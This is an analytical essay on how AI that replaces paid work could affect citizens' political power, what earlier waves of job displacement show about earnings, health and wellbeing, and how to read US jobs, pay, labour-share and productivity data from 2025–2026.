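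Owners who share voluntarily can also attach conditions. A family that lives on a company's gifts may hesitate to campaign against that company. Cheap sharing would therefore do much more to prevent poverty than to protect people's political power.

### Resistance, and AI that helps citizens

Davidson suggests that AI could make ordinary people politically stronger. Someone with an honest AI adviser could follow a complicated bill, find out which politicians had misled her and organise with neighbours who agreed with her. This would help most in countries where people can choose their own AI. In a dictatorship, the government could decide which advisers people could use, and its AI could read their messages.

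In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, for treating people as onlookers. The paper describes many ways one loss of power leads to another, but hardly any in which a loss provokes people to fight back. Jedlička recalls the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the English farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He thinks the professionals whom AI displaces may be better at organising than these workers. He also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union's stronger protections for workers softening the shock.

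Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that English constituencies close to the short-lived Swing Riots elected more supporters of reform in 1831, a year before parliament widened the vote. The rioters were losing winter work to machines. Most of them could not vote, but they influenced the election by frightening voters.

However, resistance may need to come early to succeed. Programmers and accountants can still strike, and police officers can still refuse orders. People who wait until AI has replaced them will have to rely on votes and on the goodwill of those who control the AI.

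### Money and anger in American politics

AI companies and their investors are already trying to influence elections. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. At the rate they had reached by July, OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn the combined total of about $120 million in roughly ten hours. They could afford to spend far more, although the two donations show that AI companies don't all want the same laws.

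Opponents of data centres have had successes without much money. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of US data-centre projects that protesters had helped block or delay between late March and June 2025. Residents worry about electricity bills, water and noise, and local councils can refuse permission to build. Residents don't need a job to have this kind of power, since a retired farmer can object at a planning meeting as effectively as a working engineer. They have it because AI companies need somewhere to build, but the companies can look for a more welcoming town or country.

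Investors also seem to worry about voters, since Reuters listed the Democrats' midterm victory among the causes of November's fall in AI shares. Jedlička also cites hunger strikes, union bargaining and attempts to corrupt AI training data, but judges that protests are still too small to stop AI from spreading.

All of this shows that people can still obstruct AI companies, but it happened while most adults had jobs, so it cannot show whether people could do so after losing their work.

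### Whether lost power would come back

As with lost income, much depends on how long a loss of power would last. Suppose success would leave most people 25% richer than failure if they kept political power, but 50% poorer if they lost it. Over fifty years, keeping power would gain them 12.5 years' income, and losing it permanently would lose them 25. Success would then leave them worse off on average if the chance of losing power were more than one in three. If they instead regained power after ten years, they would lose five years' income and then gain ten, so success would be better than failure however likely they were to lose power.

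People have often won back power they had lost. Polish shipyard workers went on strike in 1980, and by 1989 the union they founded had forced the communist government to hold partly free elections. Oil states can also become more democratic. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* draws the conclusion in its title from sixty years of booms and busts across countries.

Both kinds of recovery might be harder with AI. Polish workers could stop the shipyards because the government had nobody to replace them. Oil wells run dry, but a government can keep buying chips and building power stations as long as it can pay. Chips wear out within a few years, though, so a ruler who depended on foreign factories for new ones would still be vulnerable. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of chip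 production across democratic countries.

AI that fails could also cause political harm, by setting off an economic crash. The Great Depression helped Hitler take power in Germany, and it took a world war to remove him. A crash as mild as the one in the IMF's scenario seems unlikely to do anything similar, but a much deeper one could. Even then, governments would still need workers and soldiers, so people would keep the means by which they have recovered power before.

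Davidson thinks society can wait to act, because a gradual loss of power gives people time to notice it and better AI to help them respond. Forethought argues that some agreements to share power are possible only before AI becomes much more capable, while nobody knows who will end up with the advantage. *Position* proposes taxing AI now, before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. Acting early seems wiser if the loss might be permanent, because people who no longer have any power cannot make a government introduce a tax. A tax that turns out to be unnecessary can be repealed.

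## Using earlier waves of job loss as evidence

Machines have been replacing workers for more than two centuries, yet most working-age adults still have jobs. Many people conclude that AI, too, will create at least as much work as it destroys. Later generations did usually find work, but they found it because machines still could not do many tasks. Many of the workers who lost their jobs never regained their old pay, and some died earlier than they otherwise would have.

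a16z's *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, from the newsletter of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, puts the objection bluntly. Farming employed about a third of American workers in the early twentieth century and 2% by 2017, and the rest found other work. People who fear mass unemployment, it argues, wrongly assume that there is a fixed amount of work to do.

It also uses travel agents as an example. Their industry's payrolls have halved since 2000, but average weekly pay at travel agencies has risen from 87% of the private-sector average to 99%. That figure covers only the agents who stayed, and if agencies laid off their lowest-paid staff first, it would rise even if nobody got a raise. For the agents who left, a16z offers only the national employment rate, which is about the same as in 2000 after adjusting for ageing. The group is too small for a national rate to show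 what happened to it, so finding out would require studies that follow the workers themselves.

### Slow wages in industrial Britain

Allen (2009) calculated in *Engels' pause* that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12%, or about 0.2% a year. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%. By 1900 wages were therefore 2.5 times their 1780 level, not far behind output at 2.8 times, but hardly anyone who was working in 1780 lived to see wages catch up.

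Allen explains both periods with one model. New technology made capital more valuable, and the profit rate rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners invested part of these profits in more machines and factories. Wages rose with output once there was enough capital to make full use of the technology. Caselli and Manning's optimistic result about wages relies on the same process, which took two generations in Britain.

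*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020) used newer data and found a much smaller gap. By 1820, output per worker was 16% higher than in 1770 and wages were 12% higher. The gap widened after that but had mostly closed by 1850. Crafts also found that labour's share of national income rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen estimated that it fell to 44%.

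Allen and Crafts disagree about labour's share mainly because they adjust wages for different prices. Suppose a cotton worker's pay stays the same while he produces twice as much cloth, the price of cloth halves and the price of bread doesn't change. He can buy no more bread than before, even though his output has doubled, but his wage is still the same share of what his employer earns from the cloth. Allen adjusted wages for the prices of what workers bought, which is right for measuring living standards. Crafts adjusted them for the prices of what the economy produced, which is right for measuring labour's share.

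If Crafts is right, British workers' pay took a long time to improve mostly because the economy grew slowly while the population grew fast, not because owners took the gains. The period would then be a weaker precedent for AI than writers who cite Allen suggest. Average pay figures also don't show what happened to the workers whom machines replaced. Cotton handloom weavers lost well over half of their weekly earnings between about 1805 and the early 1830s.

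### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Over the next two decades AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone network, installed dial phones and mechanical switches one city at a time. This let Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compare operators in cities with and without the new equipment. They also compared the operators with other working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods, and traced both groups in the census ten years later.

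Ten years after a switch, operators were 8 percentage points less likely to still be in that job, about a third below the usual rate. They were 4 points less likely to be working at all, and those over 25 were about 7 points less likely. Women who still worked tended to be in occupations that paid about 5% less. These effects look modest partly because many young women would have left work anyway when they married. A government survey of 78 displaced operators found that 51 had jobs a year later, many at lower pay.

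Younger women who reached working age after the switch did much better. The share of 16- to 25-year-olds working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share who had any job barely changed. They became typists, secretaries and waitresses instead. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not previously employed secretaries, which suggests employers found new work for these women.

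The estimate of no change has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, so it cannot quite rule out that none of the lost jobs were replaced by new ones. New work also appeared less readily during the Great Depression and in cities that depended on manufacturing. Operators held only about 2% of young women's jobs, so the fact that offices could absorb that many typists is little evidence of whether they could absorb half the workforce.

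### Robots and Chinese imports

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work, that had more of the industries adopting robots, such as car making, with zones that had fewer. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25% to 0.5%. In an area with 100,000 adults, 60,000 of them in work, that means 60 more robots and between 180 and 340 fewer people with jobs. According to MIT Sloan, the number of American robots grew fourfold between 1993 and 2007, to about one per thousand workers.

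Studies of other countries report less harm. Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2025), in *Robots vs. Workers*, combined 33 studies and found that robots had a minimal overall effect on employment and wages, with worse results in the United States and in manufacturing. *Robots and wages* (2025) combined 55 papers and found a wage effect close to zero. It also found that researchers who study the United States seem to prefer reporting negative results, which is a reason for caution about the American findings.

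In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that new service jobs made up for the factory jobs that robots replaced. Factory workers mostly kept their jobs, often by moving to new tasks at the same employer, while young people found fewer openings in manufacturing. Robots therefore mainly hurt newcomers, whereas the loss of telephone operator jobs mainly hurt existing workers. Who loses seems to depend a good deal on how easily employers can dismiss people.

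Imports from China displaced many more Americans than robots did. Imports are not a form of automation, but a factory worker loses her job to a cheaper foreign factory in much the same way as to a cheaper machine. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed commuting zones and individual workers from 2000 to 2019. Zones more exposed to Chinese imports lost manufacturing jobs throughout, but after 2010 they gained more than enough other jobs to make up for those losses.

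Few of the new jobs went to the people who had lost the old ones. NBER's *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition* (2025), a summary of the study, reports that workers who moved from manufacturing to other sectors account for only 14% of the manufacturing decline. People who had been children in 2000 and immigrants in their first American jobs filled most of the new positions. The lowest-paid third accounted for 62% of the net job growth. Former factory workers also became less likely to move away for work. Their employment had mostly recovered by 2019, but they still held fewer well-paid jobs than similar workers elsewhere.

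All these studies compare places with one another, so they cannot show how robots or imports affected the country as a whole. Chinese imports also made goods cheaper for everyone, including people in towns that lost no factories.

### What displaced workers lose

*Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) studied Pennsylvanians who had spent at least six years with an employer that later cut its workforce by 30% or more. The table shows average yearly earnings, in 1987 dollars, for those who lost their jobs at the end of 1981 and for people who kept theirs.

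| | Lost their jobs in late 1981 | Kept their jobs | Gap | Loss due to displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 average | $21,868 | $24,672 | $2,804 | |
| 1982 | $15,669 | $24,748 | $9,079 | $6,275 |
| 1986 | $19,759 | $27,767 | $8,008 | $5,203 |

The last column shows how much the gap had widened since the 1970s. In 1986 these workers earned less than they probably would have without the layoff, and the difference equalled 24% of their old pay. About two-fifths of that loss was a pay cut, and the rest was pay growth they had missed. Five years after the layoff, the average loss for everyone in the study was about 25%. Even people who found new jobs in the same industry lost a great deal.

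Such long-serving workers made up only about 18% of displaced Americans at the time, and the others probably lost less. But Jacobson and colleagues left out a quarter of the long-serving workers who left their jobs, because they had no later earnings in Pennsylvania's records. Some had moved away, but others were probably unemployed. Including them all would have raised the estimated loss by about 15 percentage points.

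The average also covers workers whose outcomes varied widely. Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement*, studied everyone who lost a job when a firm closed in West Germany between 2000 and 2005. The most common loss over five years was about three months' pay, and roughly a quarter of workers gained financially. A minority with catastrophic losses made the average outcome worse. Even workers of the same age in the same role at the same firm often had very different outcomes.

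How quickly people find new work after losing a job seems to matter most. *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses* (Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans who were out of work only briefly lost no earnings on average, while those who were out of work for long had large and lasting losses. Part of the difference may arise because employers quickly hire the people they would have paid well anyway. But if long joblessness itself does the damage, AI that made new jobs scarce would cause large, lasting losses for many people who would otherwise have recovered quickly.

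Some displaced workers already struggle to find work. Among Americans who had lost jobs they had held for at least three years, 66.1% were working again in January 2026, 18.3% were looking for work and 15.7% had stopped looking or retired, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Workers displaced by technology seem to do somewhat worse than other displaced workers. CHRO Association's *When Tech Replaces Jobs, the Fallout Can Last Years* reports Goldman Sachs research that found they took longer to find a job and had a pay cut more than three percentage points larger.

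A failed deployment would cause losses like these too. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found that American men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs lost 1.4 years' worth of their old earnings when national unemployment was below 6%, but 2.8 years' worth when it was above 8%. A crash that pushed up unemployment would therefore do lasting harm to the earnings of the people it displaced, even if employers started hiring again soon afterwards. Successful AI would cause greater losses of this kind only if it displaced more people or kept unemployment high for longer.

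### Deaths, families and votes

For *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter matched Pennsylvania's earnings records to death records from 1980 to 2006. Long-serving men were 50% to 100% more likely to die in the year after a layoff than they would otherwise have been. Twenty years later, their risk of death was still 10% to 15% higher. If that increase lasted for the rest of his life, a man who lost his job at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier on average. Mortality rose more among men who lost more pay.

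Generous benefits reduce the danger of losing a job but don't remove it. In Sweden, Marcus Eliason and Donald Storrie found that men who lost their jobs in plant closures were 44% more likely to die over the next four years, but no more likely after that. Suicides and alcohol-related deaths roughly doubled among both men and women.

Overall death rates usually fall in recessions. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues estimated that each percentage point of extra unemployment in the Great Recession lowered US mortality by about 0.5%, partly because the air became cleaner. So a crash caused by failed AI might kill some of the people who lose their jobs while slightly lowering deaths overall.

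Justin Pierce and Peter Schott compared American counties before and after the United States permanently lowered the threat of tariffs on China in 2000. Suicides and related deaths rose more in the counties most exposed to Chinese competition, especially among white men, who held many of the factory jobs. Fatal heart attacks, however, fell in the same counties.

Anne Case and Angus Deaton called deaths from suicide, drug overdose and alcoholic liver disease "deaths of despair". These had risen steeply among white Americans without a university degree, and Case and Deaton blamed the long decline of working-class jobs and of the marriages and communities those jobs had supported. Christopher Ruhm disagreed. He calculated that worsening local economies explained less than a tenth of the rise in drug deaths, and that the spread of opioids, first on prescription and then illegally, mattered much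 more. European countries also lost factories but had no overdose epidemic on the American scale.

Both explanations may be partly right. Atheendar Venkataramani and colleagues compared counties where a car assembly plant closed with similar counties where the plant stayed open. Five years after a closure, opioid overdose deaths were 85% higher than they would otherwise have been. Job loss may have made people more likely to turn to drugs, while the supply of drugs determined how many of them died. Workers displaced by AI would therefore be especially vulnerable if another dangerous drug spread, though AI would not necessarily cause a similar epidemic.

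In an earlier study, Autor, Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that when import competition hit the industries that employed young men, fewer people married and more children grew up poor with a single parent. Autor and colleagues also point to research showing that towns exposed to imports collected less tax and cut public services, which made them less attractive to new employers.

With Kaveh Majlesi, the same three economists found that American districts exposed to Chinese imports became more likely to elect conservative Republicans if most residents were white, and liberal Democrats if most were not. Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that, across fifteen western European countries, regions more exposed to Chinese imports gave more votes to nationalist and radical-right parties.

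Displaced workers therefore had political influence, but they did not necessarily get policies that helped them. American politicians responded with new tariffs, and Autor and colleagues conclude from recent research that these did little to reduce joblessness in the places that had lost jobs. The danger with AI is that angry voters might win elections and still not get an income.

### Income, status or something to do

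A person who loses a job loses pay, social standing and a sense of purpose. A government that shared AI's profits could prevent most of the harm if it comes mainly from lost pay, but much of the harm would remain if it comes mainly from the other losses.

The largest recent American trial of cash payments suggests that money has limited effects on health. OpenResearch, a non-profit, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Results published in 2024 showed that recipients' stress and mental health improved in the first year, but this faded by the second. Their physical health did not improve. They worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group and spent most of the extra time on leisure.

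Two European trials had more lasting benefits. In Germany, 122 people who lived alone received €1,200 a month for three years. They worked as much as a comparison group and were more satisfied with their lives, according to results published in 2025. Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018 without requiring them to look for work. Recipients worked about six more days a year than other unemployed people and rated their lives 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the other group, though most people in both groups did not answer the survey.

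Lottery winners get larger sums that they can keep. Swedes who won big prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, but they did not live measurably longer. Most kept working, and they earned only about $1,000 a year less for every $100,000 they won.

None of this closely tests life without work. Most people in the OpenResearch and German trials had a job or could look for one, and they knew the payments would stop. The effects of winning money may also not mirror those of losing a salary, since a family with a mortgage may be hurt more by a 25% pay cut than helped by a 25% raise.

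An experiment in a refugee camp separated pay from work more directly. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues gave some Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh a paid job, gave others the same money without a job, and gave a third group neither. Work improved people's mental well-being much more than the money alone did. Two-thirds of those with jobs were willing to keep working for a time without pay. But the refugees had very little else to do, and the law kept most of them from working elsewhere, so a job may have meant more to them than it would to people with more ways to spend their time.

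Other studies suggest that status matters. Kerwin Charles and Melvin Stephens found that Americans were more likely to divorce after a spouse was laid off, but not after a plant closed and everyone there lost their jobs together. They were also no more likely to divorce after a spouse became disabled, although disability reduces earnings too. A layoff seems to hurt a marriage partly because it makes the worker look like a failure.

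In Germany, Clemens Hetschko and colleagues found that long-term unemployed people became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired. Their days hardly changed, since they weren't working before or after, but nobody expected them to have a job any more. People who retired straight from work were about as satisfied as before.

Stopping work does not reliably damage health either. Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore found that deaths among American men rise by about 2% at 62, when many first claim a public pension and stop working. But among Dutch male civil servants, accepting an offer of early retirement lowered the chance of dying over the next five years. Retirement is a poor guide to displacement because most retired people chose to stop, have a pension and can look back on a career.

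Lost income explains part of the harm from job loss, but probably not most of the loss of well-being. A basic income would protect people from hunger and eviction, but it would do less for people who felt useless or had nothing to do.

### What carries over to AI

The evidence on individual workers applies best to AI. If AI displaces a 50-year-old accountant while other employers are hiring, she will probably face the same risks as a Pennsylvania steelworker laid off in 1981, including worse health and years of lower pay. Her daughter might be fine, like the young women who became typists instead of telephone operators.

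The daughter's prospects depend on whether people have other work to do. Farm workers could move to factories because tractors could not assemble cars, and young women could become typists because a telephone switch could not type. Successful AI would leave far fewer tasks for people to move to, even in newly created jobs. Human wants have no fixed limit, as a16z says, but they create demand for people's work only where people are cheaper or better than AI, or where customers insist on a person. The historical record is therefore good evidence about AI that replaces a tenth of jobs, but much weaker evidence about AI that replaces most of them.

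The people who lost jobs in earlier waves were also a minority, and the working majority helped to support them. Autor and colleagues suggest that places exposed to Chinese imports recovered partly because former factory workers grew old there. Their federal pensions and health insurance brought in outside money, which paid for jobs in local hospitals and clinics. Taxes on wages elsewhere funded most of those benefits. If AI displaced workers everywhere at once, no region of employed taxpayers would be left to help, and the money would have to come from the owners of AI.

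Losing a job might bring less shame if most people had lost theirs. Andrew Clark found that unemployed British men were less unhappy in regions where unemployment was higher, presumably because their neighbours were in the same position. The evidence from German retirees also suggests that people feel better once society stops expecting them to work.

Days without structure might still be a problem. In 1931 and 1932 Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed, leaving about three-quarters of families with nobody in work. People had more free time, but they borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging. Men walked more slowly and could not say how they had spent the day. The village had not become lively or politically active, even though most families were out of work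 together.

Marienthal was also desperately poor. Benefits came to a fraction of the old wages and ran out after a time, so poverty may have caused much of the apathy. A village where nobody needed to work and everyone had a good income might instead have sports clubs, amateur theatres and more time for children. Researchers have not been able to study such a village of people in their twenties and thirties.

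## Reading the jobs, pay and output data of 2025 and 2026

The figures up to early December 2026 do not show whether AI will succeed or fail at replacing most paid work. US unemployment is 4.0%, layoffs are rare, and output per hour is growing slightly faster than its long-run average. Two findings could be early signs that AI is succeeding in a harmful way. Young people are getting fewer jobs in occupations where AI can do much of the work, and American workers receive the smallest share of output since records began in 1947. Both have other possible causes, and workers' share of output was falling long before people started using chatbots.

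### What each outcome predicts

| Sign | If AI is replacing most paid work | If deployment fails | Does it tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Rises, unless displaced workers take worse jobs | Rises for some years after a crash | No |
| Hiring | Dries up in jobs that AI can do | Dries up in most jobs, then recovers | Only if one compares occupations |
| Real wages | May rise at first, then fall | Stall in the recession, then recover | Not for several years |
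| Labour share | Falls a long way and keeps falling | Stays near its old path | Partly, since other things also lower it |
| Productivity | Grows much faster than before | Grows at about its old rate | Yes, over several years |
| Profits | Rise at companies that use AI | Fall, first at companies that sell AI | Only after the investment boom ends |

Unemployment, the most closely watched figure, is a poor guide to whether AI is succeeding at replacing labour, because a crash and mass replacement would both raise it. It could also stay low during a successful deployment if displaced workers quickly took badly paid jobs.

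A failed deployment also looks like a boom until investors stop funding it. Companies build data centres, AI developers' sales grow and few people lose their jobs. Furman's estimate that this construction has raised US GDP by about 0.3% would be the same whether the finished data centres were profitable or worthless.

Productivity and the labour share are easier to interpret together than separately. If output per hour rises quickly while the labour share falls, AI is probably doing valuable work in place of people. If the labour share falls but productivity hardly changes, so-so automation or rising profit margins are more likely explanations.

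### Few layoffs and little hiring

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell, from 4.1% to 4.0%, because people left the workforce. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the workforce has shrunk by a million in a year. One economist called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that almost everyone who wants a job has one, while others were alarmed.

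People who give up looking for work do not count as unemployed, so the low rate could hide some displacement, but not very much. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) puts unemployment at 6.9 million people. If the million people missing from the workforce were all looking for work, the unemployment rate would be about 4.6%. Some of them have surely retired, and lower immigration would also shrink the workforce.

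Employers are laying off very few people, but they are also hiring few. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that in October employers laid off 1% of their workers, close to the lowest rate on record, and hired new staff equal to 3.4% of their workforce. Only 2.1% of workers quit, which suggests that many doubt they could find something better. The low layoff rate protects people who have jobs, but slow hiring hurts those who need a first one.

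### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already replacing people concerns workers in their early twenties. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Software developers and customer service agents ranked high, while health aides ranked low. They then tracked employment by age from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

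Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones. An update later in 2025 estimated the fall at 16%. Pay barely changed, and older workers in the same occupations were unaffected or did better. The fall was concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, with little sign of it where people use AI to learn or check their work.

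The comparison removes anything that affected a whole firm in a given month, such as a cancelled contract. If a company cut all its staff by a tenth, that would not count as an effect of AI. The result also held when Brynjolfsson and his co-authors left out technology companies and computer jobs. But a company short of money may stop recruiting graduates for office jobs before it cuts anything else, and the method cannot fully separate that from the effect of AI.

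Other studies from 2025 found much smaller effects. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, found in government survey data that unemployment had risen less among workers highly exposed to AI than among those with little exposure. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They found that using chatbots had made no detectable difference to either, and they could rule out average effects of more than a percent or two.

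The Budget Lab at Yale's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast the mix of occupations was changing across the whole American labour market. If a town has 50 clerks and 50 nurses and later has 45 and 55, its mix has changed by 5%. Almost three years after ChatGPT appeared, the American mix had changed only about one percentage point more than it had over an equally long period after the internet began to spread, and part of the change had started before ChatGPT existed. The lab's updates over the following months found no clear break in the trend.

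These results do not necessarily conflict. Americans aged 22 to 25 hold roughly 12 million jobs. If a fifth of those are in the most exposed occupations, a 16% shortfall would be about 400,000 jobs, or a quarter of one percent of US employment. A change that small would hardly affect the national mix of occupations, and a survey of households could easily miss it. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, likewise saw little displacement overall but signs that AI was replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors.

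Nearly all this research predates AI agents that can do a day's programming without help. The Danish result is good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 had little effect on pay, but weak evidence about the systems companies were buying in late 2026.

### The missing white-collar jobs

A newer estimate covers workers of all ages. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026) write in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from people employers never hired, and the report presents AI only as a possible cause.

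The size of the gap depends on the assumed trend. An imaginary sector with 50 million jobs before the pandemic would have 54.7 million six years later if it grew by 1.5% a year, but 53.1 million if it grew by 1%. That half-point difference can create or remove a gap of 1.6 million jobs. The fall of 700,000 does not depend on any trend, so it is the firmer figure.

Companies also hired too many people during the pandemic, when demand for online services jumped. Job postings for software developers more than doubled, then began to fall months before ChatGPT came out. Over-hiring can explain why white-collar employment fell back to its trend, but it explains less well why employment ended up far below that trend.

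Interest rates could explain that. The Federal Reserve raised its rate from almost zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by mid-2023, which made it expensive to finance growth. From 2022, tax law also forced companies to spread their deductions for software development over several years. That made programmers more expensive to employ until Congress reversed the rule for domestic work in 2025. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) also cites interest rates and inflation, not AI, as the likely reason for weak hiring.

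Neither interest rates nor AI neatly explains when job openings fell and recovered. The Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024, yet the share of jobs that were unfilled kept falling until December 2025, when it reached 4%. By October 2026 it was back at 4.6%, even though AI had improved enormously and the Federal Reserve had just raised rates. The recovery was strongest in the industries where AI should have reduced openings most. In October alone, openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, together more than the 214,000 increase for the whole economy.

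However, more job openings do not always lead to more hiring. EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026) reports that hires fell by 104,000 in the same month. If openings in finance and professional services keep rising and employers start filling them, the case that AI caused the missing jobs will be much weaker.

The IMF has found something similar in Asia and the Pacific, where employers' demand has fallen by about 10% in occupations highly exposed to AI, even as they look for more people who can use it. Georgieva cites this finding but, in the same article, sees "no apparent impact on the job market" so far. Both can be true if the 10% refers to recruitment. If a country has 1,000 bookkeepers and 100 leave each year, replacing only 90 of them would cut recruitment by 10% but employment by only 1%. After ten years at that rate, nearly a tenth of the jobs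 would be gone without any layoffs.

Georgieva has sounded more worried in person. Three days before the article appeared, she called AI's effect on jobs "a slow moving tsunami" and said the IMF was already seeing some of it, as Kurtenbach reported.

### Lower pay instead of fewer jobs

As late as May 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote that there was "zero evidence" of job losses from AI. In July he and Sania Edlich used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models to identify the most affected occupations. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*, they found that pay was growing more slowly in those occupations, while employment had not changed. Slok concludes that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay rather than cutting jobs.

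Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found almost the reverse, with fewer young workers and little change in pay. One possible reason is that Slok and Edlich looked at workers of all ages, which would make a shortfall of young recruits hard to see. But fewer recruits would not explain the slower pay growth, because beginners earn less than their colleagues and hiring fewer of them raises average pay.

The pandemic could explain the slow growth in pay. People use Claude heavily for programming, and programmers' pay soared in 2021 and 2022 while companies were competing for them, so it might have grown slowly afterwards even without AI. Slok's suggestion is still important, because wages can fall in the task model while everyone keeps a job, and unemployment figures wouldn't show that.

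Real pay for American workers as a whole has recently fallen by one measure and risen by another. Average hourly earnings rose by 3.0% in the year to November while prices rose by about 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought slightly less. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows real hourly compensation rising by 0.7% in the year to the third quarter. Compensation includes benefits, bonuses and some gains from share options, which go disproportionately to well-paid staff. Oil is expected to cost about 41% more in 2026 than in 2025 because of the war with Iran, so higher energy prices alone could explain the fall in real earnings.

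### A record low for the labour share

Workers in American businesses outside farming received 52.7% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest figure since the series began in 1947. The Commerce Department's broader measure is also at a low. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 may be the first year since 1929 in which employees' pay and benefits come to less than half of all income. The Commerce Department's figure is lower partly because it leaves out the earnings of the self-employed, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 52.7% includes an estimate of what they earn by working.

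About seven of the eleven percentage points that workers' share of national income has lost since 2000 were lost before generative AI existed. The share was 66.2% at the end of 1960, 63.9% in early 2000, and mostly between 54% and 57% from 2010 onwards, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, and Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*.

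However, the latest fall in the labour share was quick, at a full point between the first and third quarters of 2026. Profits per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose by 18.7% in a year, while their labour costs per unit fell by 0.8%. AI replacing workers would produce this pattern, but so would expensive oil enriching energy companies, which employ few people for the money they make, or data-centre suppliers being able to charge almost any price. The labour share alone cannot show which of these is happening.

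In Fornaro and Wolf's model, a three-point fall in the labour share causes a slump if the real interest rate doesn't change. Citrini put the American share at 56% in 2024, so a fall of about three points has already happened. No slump followed, and the Federal Reserve was raising rates to restrain spending. One likely reason is investment demand from data centres, which would be temporary in the model.

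### More code, but few more products

AI has spread furthest in programming, so its effects on output should appear there first. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes proposed per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. That is a real gain, but the number of proposed changes is weak evidence that customers got anything better, especially when managers have set a target for that number.

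Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise in proportion, so the extra releases may have been worth less than the earlier ones.

Much of the work therefore seems to be held up between writing code and delivering a product. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and persuade others to use the product. This helps explain why Furman finds so little productivity gain in the national figures and why companies still employ programmers. If AI learned to do these steps, output and job losses could both rise suddenly.

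National productivity has improved, though not dramatically. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had first estimated 3.6%, and a revision that large shows that a single quarter is weak evidence. Over the full year, growth was 2.4%, compared with an average of 2.2% since 1947 and 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

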